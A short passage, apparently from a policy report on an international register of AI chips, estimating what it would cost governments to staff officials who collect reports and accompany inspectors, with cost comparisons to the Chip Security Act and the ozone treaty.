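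Governments would also need officials to collect reports, correct national records and accompany inspectors. The Congressional Budget Office expects the Chip Security Act to require ten US officials, at $240,000 each a year. If 40 states each assigned five people at the same cost, they would spend $48 million a year, nearly three times the register's budget. States with few AI chips could manage with one part-time official, while the United States and China would need many more than five. Some poorer countries that host large data centres might ask other members to pay for their officials, as the ozone treaty's richer members pay for officials in developing countries.
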